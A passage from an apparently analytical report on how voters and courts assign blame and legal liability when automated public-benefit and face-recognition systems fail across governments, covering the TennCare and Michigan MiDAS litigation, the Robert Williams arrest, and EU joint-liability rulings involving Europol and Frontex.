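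The same group later extended this work to ten failures, including some in foreign and environmental policy (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2024, *European Blame Games*). Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues (2024), in *Varieties of European Blame Games*, sorted such disputes by their main target, which can be the EU's institutions, a single member state, or nobody. When a dispute has no main target, voters hear many accusations but none dominates, which is a public form of the problem of many hands.

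In the housing allowance case, the theory implies that the ministry and the region could plausibly blame the town because it sends the refusal letters, although it had the least power over the program. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025), a German experiment with 2,277 people, supports this concern. It compared mayors with the service units that deliver local services. People held the service units highly responsible whether performance was improving or declining. They held mayors less responsible than the service units. Mayors were held more responsible for improvement than for decline, so they gained more credit than blame.

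If a program refused claims with no local office involved, the result might be more like the welfare entitlements case, with each government able to blame the others. Michigan's department has fewer governments to blame because it both owns its system and sends the letters.

### When software makes the mistake

Legal scholars and ethicists have worried that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame. If a decision turns out badly, an official who followed a program's advice can blame the program, while one who overrode it has to explain why. This gives officials an incentive to do as the program recommends.

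American researchers tested these ideas with a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone, or had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated each party's blame from 1 to 10. Two samples gathered from 2021 onwards included 2,765 people who passed any attention checks the survey used.

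Judges who followed the algorithm received about 0.8 points more blame than judges who decided alone, and judges who rejected its advice received about 0.5 points more. People also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. These differences between judges were small, and in a third sample of 1,423 people in 2022 they were no longer statistically significant. The judge's choice had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge, even in the first two samples.

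A possible explanation came from the third sample, where many people thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgement, and those people assigned more blame. The researchers cautioned that this part of the analysis was not very robust. Their story also covered only one kind of mistake, because nobody can know whether someone a judge jailed would have offended if released.

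Experiments on public agencies have produced conflicting results. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* describes a survey experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by staff. But in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. They blamed it more when they learned how deserving the victims were.

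Research on companies is closer to the Chinese result. According to *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, people see less prejudice behind discriminatory decisions made by an algorithm than by a human, and are less likely to find a company legally liable for them. But outrage and responsibility are separate, so a Dutch citizen could be less angry about a biased program than about a biased caseworker and still expect the agency to answer for both.

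The way researchers ask about blame may explain part of the conflict. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blamed an AI more for moral wrongs, and the humans around it less, when it seemed to have a human-like mind. But Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that the company's share of the blame did not fall when people rated each party separately. If respondents have to divide a fixed amount of blame, whatever they give to the AI must come from somebody else, while separate ratings let them blame everyone fully. The judge experiment used separate ratings, and the Katrina experiment used a ranking. Elections are closer to separate ratings, because a voter can punish the town, the region and the national government on three different ballots.

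The results may also differ because the Chinese story involved errors and the Dutch one discrimination, or because citizens of the two countries expect different things from officials. Nobody has yet tested the same story in both countries, so the evidence does not show which of these explanations is right. The evidence that software protects officials from voters' blame is mixed at best.

The human reviewer may be especially exposed to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) begins with a bank that discovers its AI-assisted lending team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer followed the workflow, the vendor says the model only made recommendations, and nobody can find a single decisive act. The paper argues that responsibility shifts towards the human teammate, contrary to the intuition that people would blame the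 algorithm. A caseworker who relays a program's refusal is in much the same position as the loan officer.

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had 978 Chinese participants read about a welfare decision involving AI. The story varied who had to account for the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who received the account (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants found it more legitimate for humans to answer for the decision than for the AI to do so, and they preferred the officials to the developers. The study did not measure whom they blamed.

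Most evidence about suppliers comes from services unrelated to AI. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* reports experiments with 3,600 people that repeated an earlier Western study and extended it to Hong Kong and South Korea. The results support the idea that people blame politicians less for a failed service when it has been contracted out. If this holds for software, a government could lose fewer votes over a failed system by hiring a company to run it, even if the contract left the government in charge.

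### Would clearer information help?

Research on Hurricane Katrina offers the best reason to think so. In Malhotra (2008), *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, people learned the job titles of the officials involved in the response. Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about federalism in general, but this information changed their views in the same direction and did not drive them further apart.

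By contrast, Canadian voters who merely followed politics closely hardly improved, probably because news about a failed benefits program may never mention who owns it, whereas a list of job titles shows directly who is responsible. But the researchers showed people that list as they assigned blame, and in a campaign the same facts would compete with each government's account of events. Job titles also work because people roughly know what a governor or a mayor does, but few would know what it means for a region to be a "system owner".

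A more useful notice would state who can change what. The care worker's letter could explain that the town made the decision, that the region owns the program and can order changes to it, and that the ministry supplies the wage data. This would probably help recipients, and journalists could quote it. It would work less well where the governments had never settled who could order a repair, because the notice could not accurately include that information.

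Openness about an algorithm can make decisions seem more legitimate without voters knowing which government to vote against when a decision is wrong. *Algorithmic governance* reports survey experiments with 842 senior Finnish officials and 3,245 citizens, in which transparency and human discretion made child protection decisions seem more legitimate.

Little research tests AI and levels of government together. The experiments on algorithms compare software with people, or focus on a judge, an agency or a company, while the studies of federalism cover the economy, health care or a hurricane. To combine them, researchers could give people the care worker's story and vary whether a program or a caseworker made the error, which government owned the program, whether a private supplier ran it, and which party governed at each level. They should also ask how people would vote in each election, since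 extra blame did not change votes in the judge experiment.

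## Lawsuits against one government at a time

In the hypothetical housing allowance example, the care worker might recover her money by suing a defendant that the law allows her to sue, whereas voting out the regional government would not repay her. One court ruling ended SyRI in the Netherlands, and another ended profiling in Polish job centres, but American claimants usually have to pick one government or official to sue and prove what that defendant did.

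### What a claimant has to show

Suppose the housing allowance were American, and a federal agency paid for it, a state owned the program and a city sent the refusals. The care worker could appeal the decision, as Marie Noon did in Michigan, but that would correct only her own file. To challenge the program, she would probably turn to Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute from 1871 that lets people sue a "person" who violated their federal rights while using state or local power. She would have to sue a defendant the statute covers, show that the defendant's own conduct caused her loss, and overcome any immunity.

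The state is the hardest government to sue. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally stops people from suing a state in federal court without its consent. In *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state and its agencies are not "persons" under Section 1983.

Since 1908 the Supreme Court has let claimants get round this by suing the official in charge for an order to obey federal law from now on. But a federal court can't use such an order to make the state pay for past losses. If the care worker lost 300 a month from October and won her case in June, the judge could order the state to assess her properly from June but could not award her the 2,400 she had already lost. The state might have to send her a notice explaining how to claim that money through its own procedures.

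She could also seek damages from a state official personally. Qualified immunity would protect the official unless earlier court decisions had made it clear that the conduct was unlawful. When the case involves new software, there may be no earlier decision close enough to the facts to make that clear.

Cities have neither of these protections. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city owes damages only if its own policy or established custom caused the violation, not just because it employs the person at fault. The city would probably not be liable if one caseworker threw away the care worker's payslips, but it could be if it had told all its caseworkers to ignore payslips whenever the screen showed "income above limit".

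Inadequate training can also count as a city policy, although this is hard to prove. The Sixth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan and Tennessee, heard the case of a man whom police in Saginaw, Michigan, arrested after he called 911 for help. He spent 18 days in jail, then sued the officers for false arrest and accused the city of failing to train and supervise them.

The Monell rule works poorly for shared systems because a city that has to use a state's program can argue that the policy belongs to the state. Appeals courts have disagreed about when this argument succeeds.

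| Defendant | Order to change future conduct | Damages for past harm |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Possible under federal administrative law | Limited to the kinds of claim that Congress allows |
| State | Possible in federal court, by suing the official in charge | Not under Section 1983, though a state's own law may allow them |
| State official, sued personally | Not the purpose of such a suit | Possible unless qualified immunity applies |
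| City | Possible if its own policy or custom is at fault | Possible on the same condition |
| Contractor | Of little use if the state controls the system | Possible under Section 1983 if it acted for the state and its own conduct caused the harm |

### The Tennessee Medicaid class action

In 2019, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, moved its members to a new rule-based eligibility system that Deloitte had designed and built. Thirty-five children and adults sued on behalf of everyone who had lost coverage. Law360's *A.M.C. et al v. Smith* (2020) dates the case to 19 March 2020. The plaintiffs alleged that about 250,000 children had lost coverage because of faults in the process, according to *Federal court* by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, which helped represent them.

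DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Nashville, was one of the claimants. TennCare had merged her records with another family's because both had the same case number in the old database. It then posted her letters to the wrong address, got no reply, and ended coverage for Davis and her children in August 2019. Her hospital cancelled operations to treat her anaemia and to prevent pregnancy. She got her coverage back after nearly two months, but KFF Health News reports that she became pregnant before she could rebook. She developed preeclampsia, a dangerous complication, and her son was born prematurely.

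The claimants sued only Stephen Smith, TennCare's director, in his official capacity. They asked the court to restore coverage from then on, stop further terminations until TennCare had checked every category properly, and require a notice telling people how to ask the state for past benefits. They did not ask for money, so the suit could not compensate Davis for what happened after the cancelled operations.

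Deloitte was not a defendant in the TennCare lawsuit, so the judge did not have to decide how much of the fault was Deloitte's. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say on the system's design, but she said in a 2020 declaration that TennCare and Deloitte had designed the rules for transferring the data together. She also said that a worker's typing error had contributed to Davis's case. Claimants in Rhode Island also left Deloitte out of two class actions over the system it had built there, and the state settled both while denying wrongdoing. Leaving out the vendor makes sense when the aim is to restore coverage, because only the state can do that.

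In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), TennCare argued at trial that its software, TEDS, was designed to check every category of coverage, and that mistakes came from bad data, staff errors or other defects. This was a many-hands defence within a single agency. Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee rejected it, writing that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers".

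Judge Crenshaw ruled on 26 August 2024, nine months after a five-day trial. TennCare's eligibility system had not reliably loaded data about people who qualified because they used to receive Supplemental Security Income. TennCare did not fix part of this problem until April 2023, about four years after the system's launch. Crenshaw found that TennCare's managers had known of the problem and that their slow response discriminated against disabled people.

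He also found fault with TennCare's letters and appeals. TennCare assured people that it had used the information it held to check them for its coverage groups, but its software could not reliably do this for some groups. Until December 2022, TennCare justified refusals by citing a 95-page set of rules without saying which one applied. It also denied hearings to people who, in its view, had not raised a valid dispute about the facts. Crenshaw held that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

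The claimants did not win everything. They had complained that TennCare took more than 90 days to decide appeals, but the federal Medicaid agency had temporarily waived that deadline, so Crenshaw had to find for the state on that claim. He also refused to consider evidence from the claimants' expert on disability access, who had looked mainly at records their lawyers had chosen.

In its *Defendant's Post-Trial Brief* (2024), TennCare argued that no claimant had standing (a personal stake that justifies a court order) and that no order was due, because none of them could show that the same thing would happen to them again. Crenshaw replied that TennCare had corrected some software errors but not the basic problems with its notices and appeals. If the state had repaired everything before the ruling, the argument might have succeeded, leaving people already harmed without an order.

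The ruling did not restore anyone's coverage. Crenshaw sent the parties to mediation, and the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee* explains that a hearing on the remedy would follow if mediation failed. He had also put off deciding whether the state could afford an order. In September 2024, four and a half years after the suit began, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was not final and that the time to appeal had not begun. The judge had refused an interim order in 2022, according to the court's *A.M.C. et al v. Smith* (2022).

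For much of that time, a federal decision probably protected class members more than the lawsuit did. Because of the pandemic, states suspended most Medicaid removals from 18 March 2020, the day before the suit began, until April 2023.

Even a final order might not last. An earlier group of TennCare claimants won a detailed court-approved agreement on children's care in 1998. In 2006 the Sixth Circuit held that private claimants could not enforce one part of the Medicaid Act, and the trial judge then deleted the paragraphs of the agreement that depended on that part (*John B. v. Emkes*, 2013). In June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients could not use Section 1983 to enforce Medicaid's free-choice-of-provider provision. That provision is separate from the right to a hearing, but the ruling makes Crenshaw's findings under the Medicaid Act more open to challenge. His findings on due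 process and disability rest on other law.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, a $52 million system without machine learning, to decide who had committed fraud. The agency and its contractors programmed it with logic trees, in which each fixed question leads to another question or a decision, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

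According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS found fraud if a person had earned money during a quarter but reported none for any week in it. It would therefore find fraud by someone who worked in July and August, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in September. This error, like the October payday error in the invented case, came from measuring income over the wrong period.

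MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account, though people who had stopped claiming had little reason to log in. MiDAS treated failing to reply, or choosing certain answers, as fraud, and no human took part in the decision.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period, and about 44,000 were wrong. The computer had made 40,195 of the findings alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had some involvement in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. That rate is lower, but the agency may have given staff different kinds of cases. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.

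In December 2014, the agency accused Grant Bauserman, who had collected benefits after leaving his job at a manufacturer, and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It withdrew the accusation in September and returned the money. He sued the agency for damages that year, since returning the money did not make up for taking his property without a hearing.

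The state argued that he should have used the ordinary appeals process. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices disagreed. They held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing that right, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. In a separate opinion, the court held that governmental immunity was no defence to such claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

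Under the Monell rule, a city is liable under Section 1983 only for its own policy or custom, but *Bauserman* allows the state of Michigan to be held liable for what its staff do, whether or not they were following official policy. A claimant therefore does not have to identify who approved a faulty rule, as long as someone working for the state caused the violation.

In a dissent joined by Brian Zahra, Justice David Viviano argued that creating a right to damages was the legislature's job, and that the majority had given the legislature little guidance on what would count as an adequate remedy. Justice Elizabeth Welch, who voted with the majority, would have limited damages claims to the rights listed in the constitution's first article.

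The ruling came too late to help most of the people MiDAS had accused. In 2019 the same court had held that each person had six months to act from when the state first took their money. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 could join the class. One of the three people who brought the suit had himself missed the deadline. Someone whose wages the state began taking in 2014 would have had to act while the agency still insisted that its accusations were correct.

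The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that they received more than the full amount the agency had falsely claimed from them. Just after hearing from a woman whose claim had been denied, the judge praised the result for the people the lawyers could represent within the Supreme Court's limits, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024).

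Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of people affected at about 40,000, so roughly one in 13 shared in the settlement. Some of the others did get a remedy. A separate federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, sought changes in the agency's conduct and ended in 2017 with an agreement to review past accusations. The agency had refunded about $21 million by August of that year, but the refunds did not cover losses from evictions or bankruptcies that followed the accusations.

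Another group of residents sued the contractors and individual agency officials in federal court in 2017. The defendants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* included SAS, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claims against Fast and CSG because the record did not show that they had helped develop the agency's unconstitutional policies or forms. It let the case continue against two officials, Steven Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey.

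In June 2023 the appeals court ended that part of the case too. Two of the three judges held that the officials should not have to face a jury, although the panel sharply criticised the state's use of the system (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). In the federal case, the contractors could point to the agency's policies and the officials had immunity. The state paid damages under its own constitution, with money the legislature had set aside. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, which is one of Bovens's objections to punishing organisations.

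### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams's case involved machine learning and two levels of government. In October 2018 someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Detroit shop. The Michigan State Police ran a face search for the city's police, using a still from the shop's security video. The software compared the still with a state database that included driving licence photographs and returned an old picture of Williams. The state police sent the picture to Detroit's police as an investigative lead and warned that it was not grounds for arrest.

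Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. The software had selected Williams for resembling the man in that video, so her choice did little to test the match. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

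Williams, represented by lawyers from the ACLU and the University of Michigan's law school, sued the city, its police chief and the detective in April 2021. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or hold a photo line-up based on a search result without other evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

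The audit is the most unusual part because it requires the city to look for other people who may have been harmed. British officials had not looked for such people two years after learning of the bias in their own face searches.

The agreement does not bind the Michigan State Police, which ran the search, or other police forces in the state that use its database. Suing the state police would have been difficult because the Supreme Court held in 1989, in a case against the same agency, that it is not a "person" under Section 1983. Williams could have sued the analyst personally, but she had warned Detroit not to treat the match as grounds for arrest. To get an order against the agency's director, he would have had to show that the police were likely to do the same to him again. The Supreme Court set that requirement in 1983, when it refused an order against chokeholds to a man whom Los Angeles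 police had choked. A settlement can include changes that a claimant could not have won in court, but only from a government that is willing to sign it.

### One agency searches and another arrests

Later cases have involved more agencies. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, on a warrant from North Dakota. Police in Fargo suspected her of bank fraud, partly because of a facial recognition search by police in neighbouring West Fargo. She spent more than five months in jail. The authorities released her on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

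Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search for them. In August 2024, deputies in another county arrested Robert Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. The arrest came to light in 2025.

Under the federal rules, each agency in the Lipps case would have a different defense to a lawsuit. West Fargo could say that it only supplied a lead. Fargo could point out that a judge approved the warrant, which generally protects the police unless they misled the judge or plainly lacked grounds to ask for it. The marshals and the Tennessee jail could say that they acted on a warrant that looked valid. Claims for damages against the marshals personally would be especially weak, because in 2022 the US Supreme Court all but ended lawsuits for damages against federal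 officers directly under the Constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains.

The Fargo police would probably be the best target, since they turned the lead into an accusation. Lipps would still have to show that a named officer had ignored or left out important facts, or that the city's own policy or training had caused the arrest. A judge might never consider the search itself.

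### What the suits closed, and whom they missed

| Suit | Who was sued | Result | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A.M.C. v. Smith* | TennCare's director | Finding of violations, with the remedy still undecided in September 2024 | 4 years 5 months to the ruling |
| *Bauserman* | Michigan's unemployment agency | $20 million for about 3,000 people | More than 8 years |
| *Cahoo v. SAS* | Contractors and agency officials | Two contractors dismissed, and two officials protected by immunity | About 6 years to the ruling on the officials |
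| Williams's suit | Detroit, its police chief and a detective | $300,000 and new rules for the city's police | 3 years 2 months |

The fastest case concerned one man's arrest and involved only one city. The slowest had to establish a new right to damages, so the next person who sues Michigan should not need as long.

It is harder to tell how much the suits changed the systems themselves. Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud on its own in August 2015, before Bauserman sued, although the *Zynda* suit was already under way. TennCare fixed several defects while its case was pending. The agency might have made some of those repairs anyway, but the prospect of a trial gave it a reason to. The new rules in Detroit are the clearest change a suit produced, and they apply to only one police department.

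The lawsuits were more successful at bringing out information. Hagan's declaration described how the state and its vendor had divided the work on Davis's case. Michigan's officials and Deloitte have refused to give a similar account of Noon's case.

Many of the people harmed never became part of a successful claim. Most of the people MiDAS accused missed a deadline. TennCare could not tell whom it had placed in the wrong household, so it relied on them to appeal or reapply, and people whose letters went to a stranger's address might not find out until they needed a doctor. Crenshaw wrote that eligible people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get their benefits. The claimants in his case had three non-profit organisations and a private law firm working for them (Grusin and Edwards, 2024, *Case Explainer*). Ordinary claimants could therefore probably achieve less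 than these well-known cases suggest.

None of the suits included all the governments involved. The federal government, which pays for about two-thirds of TennCare and gave guidance on its software, was not a defendant in the Tennessee suit, and the Michigan State Police were not defendants in the Detroit suit. To win against more governments, the plaintiffs would have had to prove more separate faults and overcome more immunities. Where joint liability applies, suing one liable government can be enough to recover full damages.

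## Joint liability across governments

Under joint liability, each liable government body owes the claimant the full compensation, so she can choose whichever is easiest to sue. The body that pays can then recover part of the money from the others without involving her.

### Dividing 10,000 euros

Suppose the care worker in the invented case loses her home after the wrongful refusal. A court finds that the ministry and the region both broke the law and caused her a loss of 10,000 euros. It considers the ministry 30% responsible and the region 70%, because the region owned the program.

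Under joint liability, she can sue the ministry alone for the full 10,000 euros. The ministry can then sue the region for its 7,000-euro share, which lawyers call an action for contribution. If each body owed only its own share, she would have to sue both to recover everything.

| Situation | She receives | Ministry finally pays | Region finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, and she sues only the ministry | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
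| Joint liability, and the region reimburses the ministry | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Joint liability, and the region does not reimburse the ministry | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Joint liability, and the region had already paid her 4,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

In the last row, the ministry owes her only the remaining 6,000 euros, because she cannot collect more than she lost. The region then owes the ministry 3,000 euros. The rule makes the most difference in the third row, where one body doesn't pay and the other government bears the loss instead of her.

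This ordinary form of joint liability assumes that both bodies did something wrong. The definition in the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) covers damage that several wrongdoers inflict on the same person. That definition doesn't obviously help someone who knows that one of two bodies harmed her but cannot find out which.

### A leak from one of two agencies

*Kočner v Europol* (C-755/21 P) dealt with that problem. The case concerned the handling of phone data and involved no AI.

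In February 2018 someone murdered the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová. Slovakia's National Crime Agency asked Europol, the EU's police agency, to extract data from two phones that supposedly belonged to the businessman Marián Kočner. Prosecutors later accused him of ordering the murders. A court acquitted him in 2020, and Slovakia's Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in 2021.

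Meanwhile the press published material from the phones, including intimate messages between Kočner and his girlfriend. The Spanish text of the ruling, the CJEU's *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Gran Sala)* (2024), sets out who held the data and when:

- **10 October 2018.** The Slovak agency gives Europol the phones.
- **23 October 2018.** A Europol employee delivers a hard drive with the extracted data, and the password, to the Slovak investigators.
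- **13 February 2019.** Europol returns the phones.
- **May 2019.** Newspapers begin to print information from them.
- **21 June 2019.** Europol sends its final reports.
- **May 2020.** A website publishes transcripts of the intimate messages.

Kočner argued that Europol had disclosed the material before its reports reached the Slovak authorities (Riehle 2024, *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability*). But Europol produced a signed receipt for the hard drive dated seven months before the first articles, so the Slovak investigators also had the data and the leak could have come from either agency. Kočner could not inspect either agency's records to find out which.

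In 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected his claim because he had not shown that Europol was the source. The preamble to Europol's governing regulation provides for joint liability, but the General Court held that a preamble is not binding and that the regulation's articles contained no such rule.

The Court of Justice overturned that part of the decision on 5 March 2024. Its reasoning went in four steps:

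1. Article 50(1) of the regulation lets a person claim compensation "either" from Europol or from the member state where the harmful event occurred. This could mean that the person must pick the body at fault, or that the person may pick freely.
2. The preamble explains that victims may be unable to tell which body harmed them, and that both should therefore be jointly liable. Judges cannot use a preamble to contradict an article, but they can use it to choose between two possible readings.
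3. Under Article 50(2), Europol's Management Board settles disputes between Europol and a member state over who finally pays. This second stage would have little purpose if the claimant had to prove at the start which of them was at fault.
4. A duty to identify the leaker would defeat the aim of the rule. Nor could Kočner have sued both bodies together, because claims against Europol go to the EU's courts and claims against Slovakia go to Slovak ones.

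Europol's serious counterargument was that joint liability means more than one body is responsible for the same harm, so the EU cannot owe compensation when its own staff did nothing unlawful. The ordinary rule in the 10,000-euro example works that way. But the Court read this regulation as going further, so that the victim is compensated before it is settled which body was at fault. Kočner only had to show that unlawful data processing had taken place within the cooperation and had harmed him. According to the CJEU's digest of the case, a defendant can still avoid liability by proving that the harm had nothing to do with the cooperation, for instance because it happened earlier.

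The reasoning is persuasive for a leak between two agencies, because each can search its own logs and question its own staff. But it depends heavily on the wording of one regulation, so it does not create a general rule for governments that share a system.

### The GDPR's version

The Court pointed out that the GDPR already contained a similar rule. Under Article 82(4), if several controllers or processors take part in the same processing and are responsible for the damage it causes, each owes the whole sum. Article 82(5) lets the one that pays recover the others' shares. Article 82(4) applies to joint controllers and also to bodies that made no decisions together, including contractors. A processor is responsible only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

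Under Article 82(3), a body owes nothing if it proves that it is not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Suppose the care worker's wage records leak from a file that the ministry and the region both use. She could claim full compensation from the ministry, unless it proved that the leak came entirely from the region's staff. Under the Europol regulation, by contrast, proof that the other body was at fault seems to matter only at the second stage.

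The GDPR requires the public bodies involved to produce much of the evidence. After hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's national revenue agency in 2019 and exposed the data of millions of people, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. The court also held that people's fear that their data could be misused can count as damage, but they have to show that they suffered it.

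The care worker would find it harder to use the GDPR over being refused than over a leak. She would have to show that someone broke data protection law, but the wage data was correct and the mistake was in the program's rule. She could argue that "income above limit" was inaccurate personal data, although a court might see only an error in applying the housing rules.

Police data often falls under different rules. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets police bodies that are joint controllers divide their duties by agreement, and each is then liable only for the duties it took on. Someone harmed by a false match in the Police National Database might therefore have to work out whether the Home Office or a local force had the relevant duty.

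### Frontex and the member states

Other claims against the EU follow its general rule on compensation. The claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives people rights, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice applied this rule in two non-AI cases against Frontex, the EU's border agency, which works alongside national border guards.

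*WS and Others v Frontex* (C-679/23 P) concerned a joint return operation. A Syrian Kurdish family of six reached Greece in October 2016 and said they wanted to apply for protection. Eleven days after they arrived, Greece flew them to Türkiye in an operation that Frontex coordinated. They later moved to Iraq because they feared Türkiye would send them back to Syria. They sought about 136,000 euros from Frontex.

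The General Court dismissed the claim in 2023 because it found that Frontex could not have caused the harm directly. It reasoned that only Greece could decide who had to leave and that Frontex merely gave technical and operational support. The Court of Justice found three main errors in this reasoning.

Frontex had to check that a written return decision existed for everyone on the flight. This did not intrude on Greece's powers, because Frontex did not have to review whether the decisions were right. Frontex confirmed at the hearing that Greece had sent it only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show whether they had return decisions. Greece's liability for what happened on the flight did not rule out Frontex's liability.

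The last error concerned the costs of the family's move to Iraq, which the General Court had attributed to their own choice. The Court of Justice said that a victim's decision does not break the causal link if it was a reasonable response in the circumstances. The same reasoning could apply to a person who loses a benefit and takes out an expensive loan to pay the rent.

The CJEU did not find that Frontex caused the damage. It stated that a failure to check is not automatically a cause, and it sent the case back to the General Court to examine the facts.

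The Court also left joint liability undecided. After Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court, gave her opinion in June 2025, Kunst (2025), in *Advocate General Ćapeta's Opinion in WS and Others v Frontex*, asked whether joint liability would end the agency's "shielding". But the Court refused to consider the argument because the family had not properly raised it before the General Court. It did remark that joint liability departs from the general principles of EU liability, which suggests that a claimant may need a specific rule like the one for Europol.

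The family had already obtained 75,000 euros from Greece, plus 1,500 for costs, in a settlement that the European Court of Human Rights approved in February 2023. If joint liability applied, any part of that money covering the same losses would reduce what Frontex owed.

*Hamoudi v Frontex* (C-136/24 P) was about an alleged pushback, in which border officials force people out without considering their asylum claims. Mr Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos in April 2020, and that police took his group's phones and put them out to sea on a raft with no engine. He says a Frontex surveillance plane flew over them twice. He claimed 500,000 euros from Frontex. The General Court dismissed the case without a hearing. It found that his statement, a press article and four photographs did not prove conclusively that he had been present at the alleged pushback.

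The CJEU (2025) held that demanding conclusive proof set too high a standard, because it would give Frontex immunity in practice. People in Hamoudi's position can hardly gather evidence, whereas Frontex was running two operations in the area and probably had relevant records. A claimant therefore needs only prima facie evidence that the pushback happened and that he was present, meaning evidence that is credible unless someone rebuts it. The judges accepted Hamoudi's detailed and consistent account, which the press article supported. The General Court must now obtain Frontex's records and hear the case properly. If nothing rebuts his evidence, it must treat the pushback as proved.

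He would still have to show that Frontex itself acted unlawfully and that its conduct caused his damage. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the rulings redefine the division of responsibility between Frontex and member states. That is a fair description of Frontex's duties, but neither ruling decided how the agency and Greece would divide a payment. Kunst (2026) welcomed the recognition of the agency's own obligations as long overdue.

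### The state answers for its regions and towns

Within one country, a different principle helps people whose claims rest on international or EU law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a region or town. Other countries deal with the state as a single legal person, and without this rule a state could avoid its promises by handing the work to a province. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts widely accept the rule.

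A state can be held responsible for a regional authority's actions even when its central government tried to stop them. Georgia's Supreme Court acquitted Tengiz Assanidze in 2001, but the authorities in the region of Adjara kept him in prison for another three years, although the central authorities tried to get him out. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Georgia responsible, told it to secure his release and awarded him 150,000 euros.

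EU law takes a similar approach to compensation. Klaus Konle, a German, sued the Republic of Austria after regional authorities in Tyrol refused him permission to buy land there. In *Konle* (1999), the Court of Justice held that a member state cannot escape liability for a breach of EU law by pointing to how it divides powers among its own authorities. The national government must ensure that some public body pays the compensation, but the money does not have to come from its own budget.

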